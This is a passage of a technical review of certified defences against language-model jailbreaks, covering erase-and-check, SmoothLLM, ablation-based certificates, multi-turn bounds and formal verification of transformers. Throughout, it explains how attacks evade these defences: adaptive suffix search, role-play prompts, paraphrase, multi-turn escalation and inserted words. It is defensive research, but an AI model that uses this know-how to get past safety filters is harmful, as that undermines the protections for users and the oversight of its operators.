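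The certified accuracies for all three forms of attack are 92% and 100%. The 100% comes from 120 successes out of 120, which would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 97.5%, even if future requests came from the same source. The source is also narrow. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists AdvBench among the existing collections of harmful requests and warns that many such collections contain duplicates. If the 120 included near-copies of the training requests, the test was easier than it should have been.

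Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless prompts that ChatGPT had written, such as a question about how solar energy works. When they erased only suffixes, Llama 2 passed at least 97% of these prompts and DistilBERT at least 98%, for every d up to 30. With blocks, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as d grew, and they stopped at d = 12. With scattered tokens they stopped at three. DistilBERT was fast enough to go further:

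| Added tokens | d | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| One block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The time for one block hardly changes between d = 10 and d = 30, but only because the test prompts were so short. They averaged about 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt contains just 105 blocks, counting all lengths. A 40-token prompt has 610 blocks of up to 20 tokens, so longer prompts would take more time and have more chances for a false alarm than the table shows.

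Erase-and-check rejects a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags any version of it, so false alarms become more likely as the number of checks grows. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, erase-and-check would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks, 46% with 611 and nearly all of them with 10,701. The real rates should be lower, because versions of the same prompt are similar and the filter's errors on them tend to occur together. DistilBERT's results show that training on erased fragments can keep the false alarm rate very low, at least for short and clearly harmless prompts.

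Even a perfect filter would cause some false alarms. Without the four words "make it harder to", the harmless question "How can I make it harder to steal a car?" becomes "How can I steal a car?", which a filter should flag. An attacker could produce the harmless question by inserting those four words into the harmful one, so any defence that guarantees detection after a four-word insertion must reject the harmless question too. The threat model limits the number of added tokens regardless of whether they change the meaning, so better filters can't remove these false alarms.

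### Faster variants without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three variants that check fewer versions, and tested them with a form of GCG adapted to attack the DistilBERT filter. Adding 12 tokens with this attack reduced the detection rate of the filter alone from 100% to zero.

RandEC checks a random sample of the erased versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of attacked prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the filter's score for "harmful". After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of attacked prompts in less than 0.06 seconds per prompt, and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to search for tokens to erase. After 100 steps, it detected 76% of attacked prompts in under 0.4 seconds per prompt.

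The attack targeted the filter, not these variants, so an attacker who knew about them might do better, as Athalye and colleagues did against image defences in 2018. If the suffix has 20 tokens and d is 20, only one erased version is the original request, and RandEC's 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. RandEC caught over 90% of the attacked prompts because the GCG suffixes also stopped working when only partly erased. Against a suffix that still worked when partly erased, RandEC's provable detection rate is only 30% of the filter's own rate.

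### What falls outside the guarantee

The certificate applies only if the attacked prompt contains the harmful request word for word. If the attacker replaces "steal a car" with "take a car without the owner's knowledge", deleting tokens can't restore the original. The certificate also doesn't cover translations, code words or other paraphrases. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. The certificate could cover a few substituted words if the filter had to flag the request even with those words missing, but it would then apply to fewer requests and still wouldn't cover a complete rewrite.

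The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses without any attack. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of AdvBench, and an attacker needs no suffix for those requests. Miss rates vary greatly between filters. When Chao and colleagues compared automatic judges with human experts on 300 prompts and responses, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful cases, Llama Guard 2 missed 10.9%, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters missed 5.5%. The models were judging whether a response was a successful jailbreak, so these are not certified accuracies for prompts, but a certificate built on a filter inherits the filter's error rate on prompts.

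*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tries to prove properties of the filter itself. It defines regions that represent kinds of harmful behaviour and checks whether each region scores entirely above the classifier's threshold or contains a counterexample. Erase-and-check, by contrast, relies on a measured detection rate, which holds only for requests like those in the test.

Some requests are harmful only in context, so an attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages that are each harmless on their own. A filter that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag, and erasing tokens from a harmless message doesn't add the missing context. The procedure could check the whole conversation, but the number of tokens would grow with each turn. If the attacker's earlier messages count as added text, they may also be far longer than any practical d.

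Finally, the certificate applies only to the filter's label and doesn't show that the language model's answer is safe. It also covers only text that passes through the filter, which may not include the tool results and stored memories read by an agent, a system in which a language model plans steps and uses tools.

### Independent tests in 2026

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks, which it was not designed for. They collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources. One has the model play the survivors of a plane crash, who answer every question without regard to the law. These prompts contain no nonsense to erase, because the story itself makes the model comply. They were also long, averaging about 400 tokens.

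Pratap and colleagues ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. With no defence, 13.33% of the attacks succeeded. Four models refused all 100 prompts, Phi-4 complied with 24, and Granite 4.1 with 56. With erase-and-check, 13.16% succeeded, whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end. They had predicted this before looking at the data, because erasing the end leaves the opening of the story in place, and no shortened version is a plain harmful request.

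The measurements need some caution because they don't fit the 2023 procedure well. Erase-and-check can only reject a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so it should never make a model easier to attack, apart from chance differences between runs. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0 to 11% on DeepSeek-r1 and from 0 to 4% on Gemma 4. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful jailbreaks among the cases where every erased version was "unsafe", but the published procedure would have rejected all of those prompts. Their implementation probably differs from it, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many role-play prompts erase-and-check would stop, which depends mostly on the filter. Their theoretical point doesn't depend on the measurements. The theorem doesn't cover these prompts because they don't meet its condition.

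In the same study, DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 75.7% of conversations in which the attacker spread the request over four turns. The conversations used a different defence, a monitor that read the whole conversation after each turn.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences in a common set-up. Nine attacks still succeeded 21.11% of the time on average against Llama-3.1-8B with erase-and-check in place. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose from 8% without a defence to 46.8% with erase-and-check. Kumar and colleagues had reported false alarms of 3% or less at d = 20. Differences in the filter and in the choice of harmless requests could both contribute to the gap. Tests of over-refusal usually include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are more likely than a question about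 solar energy to contain a harmful fragment.

Surveys now treat erase-and-check as one of the slower filters. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists four defences that screen prompts before the model sees them, and only erase-and-check needs repeated passes. Small filters have also improved without erasing anything. *Reflex-Guard* reports detecting 95.9% of harmful prompts in its tests, including every GCG suffix attack. Erase-and-check therefore adds less against GCG, the attack that inspired it, although catching known suffixes does not guarantee that a filter will catch new ones.

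Newer work on certificates tries to avoid the exhaustive search. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deletes random parts of the user's text, keeps the system's instructions fixed, and derives its guarantee from the results on the random samples.

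## What do certificates based on random changes to a prompt guarantee?

Erase-and-check needs a separate check for every set of tokens that an attacker might have added, and the number of sets quickly becomes too large. Randomized smoothing avoids this by altering the prompt at random many times and taking a vote, so the number of checks doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Some of these defences have a proof that covers every attack up to a given number of changed tokens. Others have a proof that covers only attacks that break easily, and their developers assumed or measured that fragility but did not prove it.

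### Voting on incomplete copies

Gaussian noise doesn't work on tokens. Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) describes an alternative developed for images. The method keeps k of the input's d positions, chosen at random, hides the rest, and classifies what is left. It repeats this many times and returns the most common class.

Suppose an attacker changes r positions. If the random choice hides all r of them, the attacked input and the original produce exactly the same copy. This happens with probability

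ρ = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The attacker can influence only the other copies, so no class can gain or lose more than a share 1 − ρ of the votes. With two classes, the decision is safe if the winner's share p satisfies

p > 0.5 + (1 − ρ)

If each copy of a 50-token prompt keeps 10 tokens and an attacker changes two, both changed tokens are hidden with probability (40 × 39)/(50 × 49) = 0.637. The attacker therefore influences 36.3% of the copies, and the winning label needs more than 86.3% of the votes to be certified. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than three changed tokens, because with four changes, 60% of the copies contain at least one changed token.

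The proof holds for any classifier and for anything the attacker writes in the changed positions. As in Gaussian smoothing, developers estimate p from random samples, so the certificate holds with high probability. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels and still classified about 97% of the digits correctly, with a median certificate of eight changed pixels. When they kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%. On ImageNet, their median certificate was 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for a method from the same year that added random noise.

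Other researchers adapted smoothing to text classifiers. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) names SAFER (2020), RanMASK (2023) and Text-CRS (2024). SAFER certifies against synonym substitution, RanMASK masks random words, and Text-CRS covers synonym substitution as well as inserted, deleted and reordered words. All of these certify a label, which for a chat model could be "refused" or "complied".

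### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that GCG suffixes are brittle. The suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open language models, but on fewer than 1% after 10% of the suffix's characters were randomly replaced.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or replace one continuous stretch. The language model answers every copy, and a judge, usually another program, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers if more than half are jailbroken, and one of the others if not. The user always receives the answer to an altered prompt, so SmoothLLM is not a filter.

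Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With α = 0.8 and five copies, the chance that the majority vote succeeds is 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942. The vote helps only if α is above one half. With α = 0.4, voting over five copies lowers the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.317.

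To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable": the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. If the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces M characters, then

α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and m_S

A small correction accounts for random replacements that match the original character. (The SmoothLLM paper prints C(M, i) as the first factor, which is probably a typo.) The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters and k is 8, α is about 0.78, and the defense has a success rate of 0.93 with five copies.

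The calculation is correct if its assumption about the attacker's text holds, but the attacker chooses that text. The formula covers only suffixes that stop working after k changes, whereas the ablation theorem covers every change of a given size. An attacker can search for a suffix that survives typing errors, or write a fluent request that a language model can read despite them. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, but on Vicuna and GPT-4 it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes persuasive prompts for another.

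### A stronger attack

Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM with a version of GCG adapted to it, and found it no more effective than ordinary GCG. In an independent test, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a stronger attack that they built, I²-GCG, described in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. I²-GCG optimises a 20-token suffix against the whole defended system instead of the language model alone. It also ensures that the system reads exactly the tokens the search produced, since one extra space can change how a prompt divides into tokens. Without this step, the attack's success rate against another defence fell from 88% to 9.3%.

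The I²-GCG attack was tested on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with three models. With four defences that use no randomness, including one that trains a protective prefix, the models refused between 0% and 2% of the requests. With SmoothLLM, Vicuna refused 62%, Llama 2 refused 68% and Llama 3 refused 64%. About a third of the attacks therefore succeeded against SmoothLLM, whose developers had reported a success rate below 1%, although the settings may have differed.

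Chen and colleagues think even these refusal rates overstate the protection. Random changes make it hard for a search to tell whether it is improving, so it can miss attacks that exist. Earlier searches also missed attacks on the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. SmoothLLM's proof doesn't rule out attacks missed by a search, because a better search could find suffixes that aren't brittle.

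### What ordinary users lose

Altering characters also makes harmless prompts harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with 5% of the characters altered and 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Llama 2 therefore lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The loss grew as SmoothLLM altered more characters.

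Robey and colleagues describe a variant meant to avoid this loss. It treats a prompt as an attack only if every randomly changed copy produces a jailbreak, and otherwise lets the model answer the original prompt. They report that it matches the undefended model on an instruction-following test and resists GCG and PAIR about as well as the original defense. Taken literally, this procedure would fail against a brittle attack, which works on the original prompt but not on most copies, because the model would then answer the attacked prompt. Their code probably differs from the description.

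Another approach is to reword the prompt while keeping its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses a trained network to choose rewrites such as paraphrases, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than the other defences it tested. But a paraphrase can change every token, so the ablation theorem no longer applies and the evidence is experimental.

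There is still no independent comparison of usefulness. Xu and colleagues' 2026 systematisation of jailbreak research lists SmoothLLM among the defences that need several rounds of inference for each prompt, but its benchmark tests five other defences. The most effective of the five, Hidden State Guard, examines the model's internal activations as the model reads the prompt. It needs one extra pass and caused little or no loss on mathematics and logic questions.

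### Measuring fragility instead of assuming it

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption and found that it fails. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, using versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters, and altered more and more characters. The success rate fell quickly at first but never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with scattered characters replaced, they fitted the curve

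success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 15% after two changes and 4.4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The earlier formula for the vote stays the same, but α now has only a lower limit:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k of the altered characters fall in the suffix)

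In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%, which the curve reaches at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24 characters. At least six of these fall in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.93. By the formula, three copies are enough for the defence to succeed 98.6% of the time, though they suggest using ten.

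The old assumption overstated SmoothLLM's protection, although they describe it as too conservative, because it implied that SmoothLLM stops attacks that sometimes survive. They prove their inequality, but they estimate ε from known attacks on two small models and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded about a third of the time against SmoothLLM as a whole, which suggests that an attacker who does adapt can find suffixes with a much higher ε.

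Another problem is that the definition sets a separate ε for each suffix, while the curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%, for which the formula gives 98.6% protection. The real figure is about 95%, and adding copies can't improve it, because the suffixes that survive any change succeed on every copy and so always win the vote.

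### Proofs that cover every replacement

Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack by certifying a detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. They alter the prompt's tokens at random, run the detector on each version, and measure the share p_A that it labels harmful. They then ask how far this share could fall if an attacker changed d tokens.

Each altered version has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked one. The least favourable detector labels as "harmful" the versions whose probability falls most when the attacker changes the prompt, until their total probability under the original prompt reaches p_A. Choosing these versions is a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the best combination of items. If the detector outputs a score, a version can count in part, and taking the versions in order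 of their probability ratio solves the problem exactly. If the detector outputs only yes or no, each version counts fully or not at all, which can give a slightly better bound. The reasoning is the same as in Gaussian smoothing, but applied to tokens.

The certificates cover only a few changed tokens. Chen and colleagues smoothed a detector built on GPT-4o by replacing tokens with random ones, and its average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 tokens. For a detector built on Llama 3, the average was 6.41 tokens when they assumed the attacker could write only in a padded region at the end of the prompt. Their own attack used 20-token suffixes.

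A detector can certify larger changes if it flags a prompt when less than a majority of the copies look harmful. In the 50-token ablation example, flagging a prompt whenever more than 10% of the copies look harmful would raise the largest certifiable change from three tokens to nine. It would also flag more harmless prompts, since a few misleading fragments would be enough.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

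*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, from February 2026, reports much larger certificates for a method it calls Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method applies randomized ablation only to the user's text. It hides tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, because deleting them would shift the positions of the rest. Its developers also trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to recognise harmful requests from incomplete prompts.

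In their tests, GCG succeeded on 84.2% of requests without a defence and on 1.2% when each copy of the prompt kept 70% of its tokens. The success rate of TAP, an attack that uses a language model to refine its prompts, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. These rates are for particular attacks and could be accurate even if the certificates are not.

The certificates have a serious problem. The proof correctly concludes that the winning label must lead the other by more than 2(1 − ρ), which for two labels is Levine and Feizi's condition. But the theorem itself prints the condition as

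p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

where p_A and p_B are the two labels' shares of the votes, and the published algorithm uses this version. It is too lenient. In the 50-token example, the right side is −0.27, so the rule would certify any winning label, even one with 51% of the votes, although the attacker can influence 36% of the copies.

The reported radii are larger than any that could be proved from the votes. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, one changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse even a unanimous vote. The table compares the reported radii with the largest that the correct condition allows, and gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four answer choices per question.

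| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

The error in the printed condition doesn't fully explain the difference. At 70%, the developers report an average radius of 14.6, but even the lenient condition allows a radius of at most 7 with their 100,000 samples.

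With the correct condition, a certificate for six changed tokens would require hiding 90% of the prompt. Accuracy would then fall to 34.2%, not far above the 25% from guessing. The theorem also covers only replaced tokens, while GCG adds new ones, so the certificate wouldn't apply directly to the attack in the main experiment.

The usefulness figures also conflict. The paper defines benign accuracy as the MMLU score, but for the 70% setting it gives 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another. This makes it hard to rely on the reported drop in benign accuracy from 96.5% to 74.3% with SmoothLLM. Xu and colleagues' systematisation doesn't include the paper's method, and the published tests of it appear to be the developers' own.

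### Conversations with many turns

All these guarantees concern a single prompt, but an attacker can spread a request over a conversation, and Liu and colleagues extend certificates to this case. They define p as the lowest probability, over every safe state of the conversation and every message the attacker may send, that the next turn is also safe. The probability that k turns all stay safe is then at least p^k, even if the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

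To improve on it, they introduce "safety persistence". A system has this property if, with probability at least β, each turn leaves the conversation safe and not much closer to becoming unsafe. This gives a bound of β^k, which they present as better than p^k when β is larger than p. But under their own definitions, β can never be larger than p. Any turn that meets the persistence condition is also safe, so the probability of a safe turn is at least β in every state, and p is the lowest of these probabilities. In their test on Llama 2, β was 0.79 and p was 0.78, which is possible only because they estimated both from samples.

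The paper also groups conversations into clusters and bounds the risk separately for turns within a cluster and for moves between clusters. The final method combines this bound with persistence. The combined bound equals the cluster bound multiplied by β at least once for every move, so it can't exceed the cluster bound alone. Yet for five turns with Llama 2, the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the clusters alone. The gain over the simple product in the table is therefore doubtful.

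| Model | Turns | Simple product p^k | Combined bound | Measured safety under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |

The last column shows how often every turn stayed safe under an attack modelled on Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. Liu and colleagues note that these results are always above the certified bound. This doesn't confirm the bound, because it applies only if each of the attacker's messages is within five character edits of a reference message, and they acknowledge that Crescendo's messages aren't. The bound also relies on estimates from 100 samples per cluster. A true certificate needs the worst case over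 all safe states, which a sample of that size can miss.

The uncertified defences are also weakest against attacks over several turns. Xu and colleagues tested one such attack, ActorBreaker, on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and it succeeded in 25% to 79.5% of attempts. Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all attempts using most other attacks, but reduced ActorBreaker's success by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3.

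## Can formal verifiers handle language models directly?

The certificates for prompts described so far come from running the network on many altered versions of a text and using only its answers. A formal verifier instead computes bounds on the values inside the network, as it does for image classifiers. Researchers have done this for small text classifiers and for some transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. But those transformers are tiny by today's standards, and a 2026 attempt to cover all of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, relies partly on an estimate.

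### Turning words into boxes

A language model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Bound propagation needs a range for each number, so a verifier must first represent possible word changes as a region of embeddings.

The usual threat model is word substitution. *S-GBT*, a 2026 paper on certifying text classifiers, gives each word a set of synonyms, defined as the nearest words within a fixed embedding distance. The attacker may replace any number of words with their synonyms, and the classifier is robust if every resulting sentence gets the correct label. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹, which is too many to test one by one.

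In 2019 two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to this problem. In the simplest version, the verifier finds the lowest and highest values that a word's synonyms take in each dimension of the embedding. These limits form a box that contains all the synonyms. Twenty boxes, one for each word, cover all 10¹⁹ sentences, and IBP can bound the classifier's output for all the sentences at once.

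The boxes also contain many points that match no word. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, "film" is (1, 0), "movie" is (2, 1), and the classifier's score is the first number minus the second. Both words score 1. The box allows any first number from 1 to 2 and any second number from 0 to 1, so the score can range from 0 to 2. The convex hull is a tighter region. Here it is the line segment between the two words, where the score is always 1.

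### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers are harder to bound than the networks in the earlier sections because of attention, the step that lets each token collect information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Token i gives token j the score

a_ij = Q_i·K_j / √d

where Q_i is the query of token i, K_j is the key of token j, and d is their length. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

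s_ij = e^(a_ij) / Σ_k e^(a_ik)

The result for token i is the sum of all the values V_j, each multiplied by its weight s_ij.

An ordinary layer multiplies changing inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, the query is 1 + x and the key is 1 − x. The query and key each lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their product between 0 and 4. But the product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. The bound of 4 is too high because the query equals 2 only when x = 1, and the key equals 2 only when x = −1.

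This looseness compounds with depth. If the next layer squares the result, the true range is still 0 to 1, but the interval grows to 0 to 16. Another such layer makes it 0 to 256.

Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound. When the query q and the key k both lie between 0 and 2, their product never exceeds q + k, which is 2 in this example. Splitting x at 0 tightens the bound further. When x is positive, q lies between 1 and 2 and k between 0 and 1, so the product never exceeds q + k − 1, which is 1. The same limit holds when x is negative. GenBaB, part of α,β-CROWN, uses this kind of splitting to extend branch and bound to products and other general nonlinearities. But even with a prompt of only eight tokens, one attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 model multiplies about 28,000 pairs of query and key numbers.

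Softmax adds another error when a verifier bounds each weight separately, because this ignores that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.70, between 0.20 and 0.45, and between 0.20 and 0.40, and we want to prove that the first is always the largest. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.45, so the proof fails. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for the second. The third can't exceed 0.35 for the same reason, so the first is always the largest. The network then multiplies the weights by the values, which are also uncertain, and this loosens the bounds again.

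Shi, Zhang and colleagues published a verifier for transformers in 2020 that handles these steps with linear relaxation. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published one in 2021 that uses zonotopes instead. They reported average certified radii 28 times as large as the previous best. They also certified long sentences against synonym substitution where testing every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

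Researchers were still working on the same two operations in 2026. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) aims for tighter bounds by optimising the softmax exactly. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) deals with a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer.

### How large are the transformers that verifiers can handle?

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. According to the benchmark's description in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the verifier must prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the class.

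| Network | Layers | Attention heads | Patches per image | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 59.78% |
| Adversarial training with a small IBP loss | 3 | 3 | 16 | 62.21% |

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalisation, which transformers normally use to rescale each token's numbers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input, so a verifier must bound the result without knowing that number exactly. Batch normalisation is an ordinary linear step after training because its scale is then fixed. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances unproved in 2026, though the team had removed those that a simpler method could easily prove.

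Verifiers can handle larger transformers that have few inputs. Several tools completely solved the taxiing benchmark, where some networks also contain transformer layers, but those networks have only four inputs, while a short prompt to a language model has thousands.

In the text benchmark safeNLP, the tools verify only a small classifier, not the transformer language model. The language model turns each sentence into a single embedding of 30 numbers, which the classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, then labels. The proofs cover boxes of embeddings but don't show which sentences the language model would map into those boxes.

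Image verification has a more settled practice than text verification. *NLP verification*, an article on finding a general method of certifying text models, reports that computer vision has developed common standards and pipelines for such proofs.

### GPT-2 from the inside

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies attention inside pretrained language models. Its method stores each product as a quadratic formula instead of enclosing it between planes. For the example above, it would store 1 − x² and find the exact maximum of 1, since the square can only lower the value. It also keeps the condition that the softmax weights add up to 1.

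The main test was whether the token an attention head weights most stays the same when every number in the input embeddings changes by a small amount. The table shows the percentage of cases each method proved. Attacks set the upper limit.

| Model and layer | Largest change | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | IBP | Upper limit from attacks | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic model (1,218 parameters), layer 1 | 0.02 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | under 0.1 |
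| BERT-tiny, layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 95.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small (124 million), layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 | about 5 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 78.1 | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 90.9 | about 2,700 |

The two rows for GPT-2 small show how quickly the bounds loosen. Between the first and second layers, the share CROWN proved fell from 43.5% to 0.2%, while the upper limit from attacks rose slightly. The second layer therefore appears to be harder to bound, not less robust. For GPT-2 medium, each input took 45 minutes, and the share the method proved was less than half the upper limit from attacks.

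GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and bounding them one after another would give bounds too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate the whole stack of layers by a linear function around the original input and add a remainder to cover the error. They then check whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change by up to 0.002. The method proved that this token stayed ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens on 45 of 50 inputs, taking about 18 seconds per input. It uses a cruder bound for the rest of the vocabulary, which has over 50,000 tokens, and with all tokens included it certified 20 of the 50 inputs.

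The remainder is the weak point of these certificates. A certificate is guaranteed only if the remainder covers the largest error anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that ensures this, but their results for deeper layers and whole models instead use an estimate from sampled points, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. On a four-layer synthetic transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed bound. They describe all their certificates as sound, and strong attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. But sampling can miss the largest error, and the attacks could have missed a counterexample, so the 20 certificates for GPT-2 are good evidence of robustness, not proofs. The results for the first layer don't depend on the estimate.

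The prompts had only eight tokens, and longer ones quickly run into memory limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard versions of IBP and CROWN must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of their bounds on one GPU. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to get around this limit.

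To bound the neurons between two attention steps, CROWN needs a coefficient for each pair of neuron and input value. With eight tokens, GPT-2 small has 6,144 input values and 24,576 of these neurons per layer, and the coefficients take up about 0.6 gigabytes. With a thousand tokens, they would take up about 9 terabytes, but the larger GPU in VNN-COMP has only 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can compute the coefficients in pieces, but that takes longer.

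VGGNet16, the image classifier in VNN-COMP, has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small, so parameter count alone is not the obstacle to verifying language models. Size still matters, since the open models that Pratap and colleagues attacked with role-play prompts are 110 to 280 times as large as GPT-2 small.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem of depth by verifying GPT-2 one layer at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using a few features that people can read, such as one that responds to the idea of a pathogen. A verifier bounds the largest difference between the replacement's output and the original's. In one layer near the start of GPT-2, the difference provably stayed below 1 for one type of replacement. The bound grew in later layers, but so did the differences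 that attacks found, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Training the replacement on the verified bounds cut the provable difference in a middle layer by about 90%.

Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They build the region for each layer from the convex hull of the values that altered sentences produce at that layer, instead of carrying the original region through all the earlier layers. A sentence whose values fall outside this hull has no certificate, even if it uses only permitted synonyms.

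Both studies come from the Technical University of Munich, where Ladner and Althoff also work on CORA, a verifier that competes in VNN-COMP. In this group, work on language models grew out of formal verification and continues alongside it.

### What does a box around an embedding contain?

The changes permitted in the GPT-2 tests are too small to turn one token into another. Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving each number by 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A certificate for changes this small therefore covers no other prompt that a user could type.

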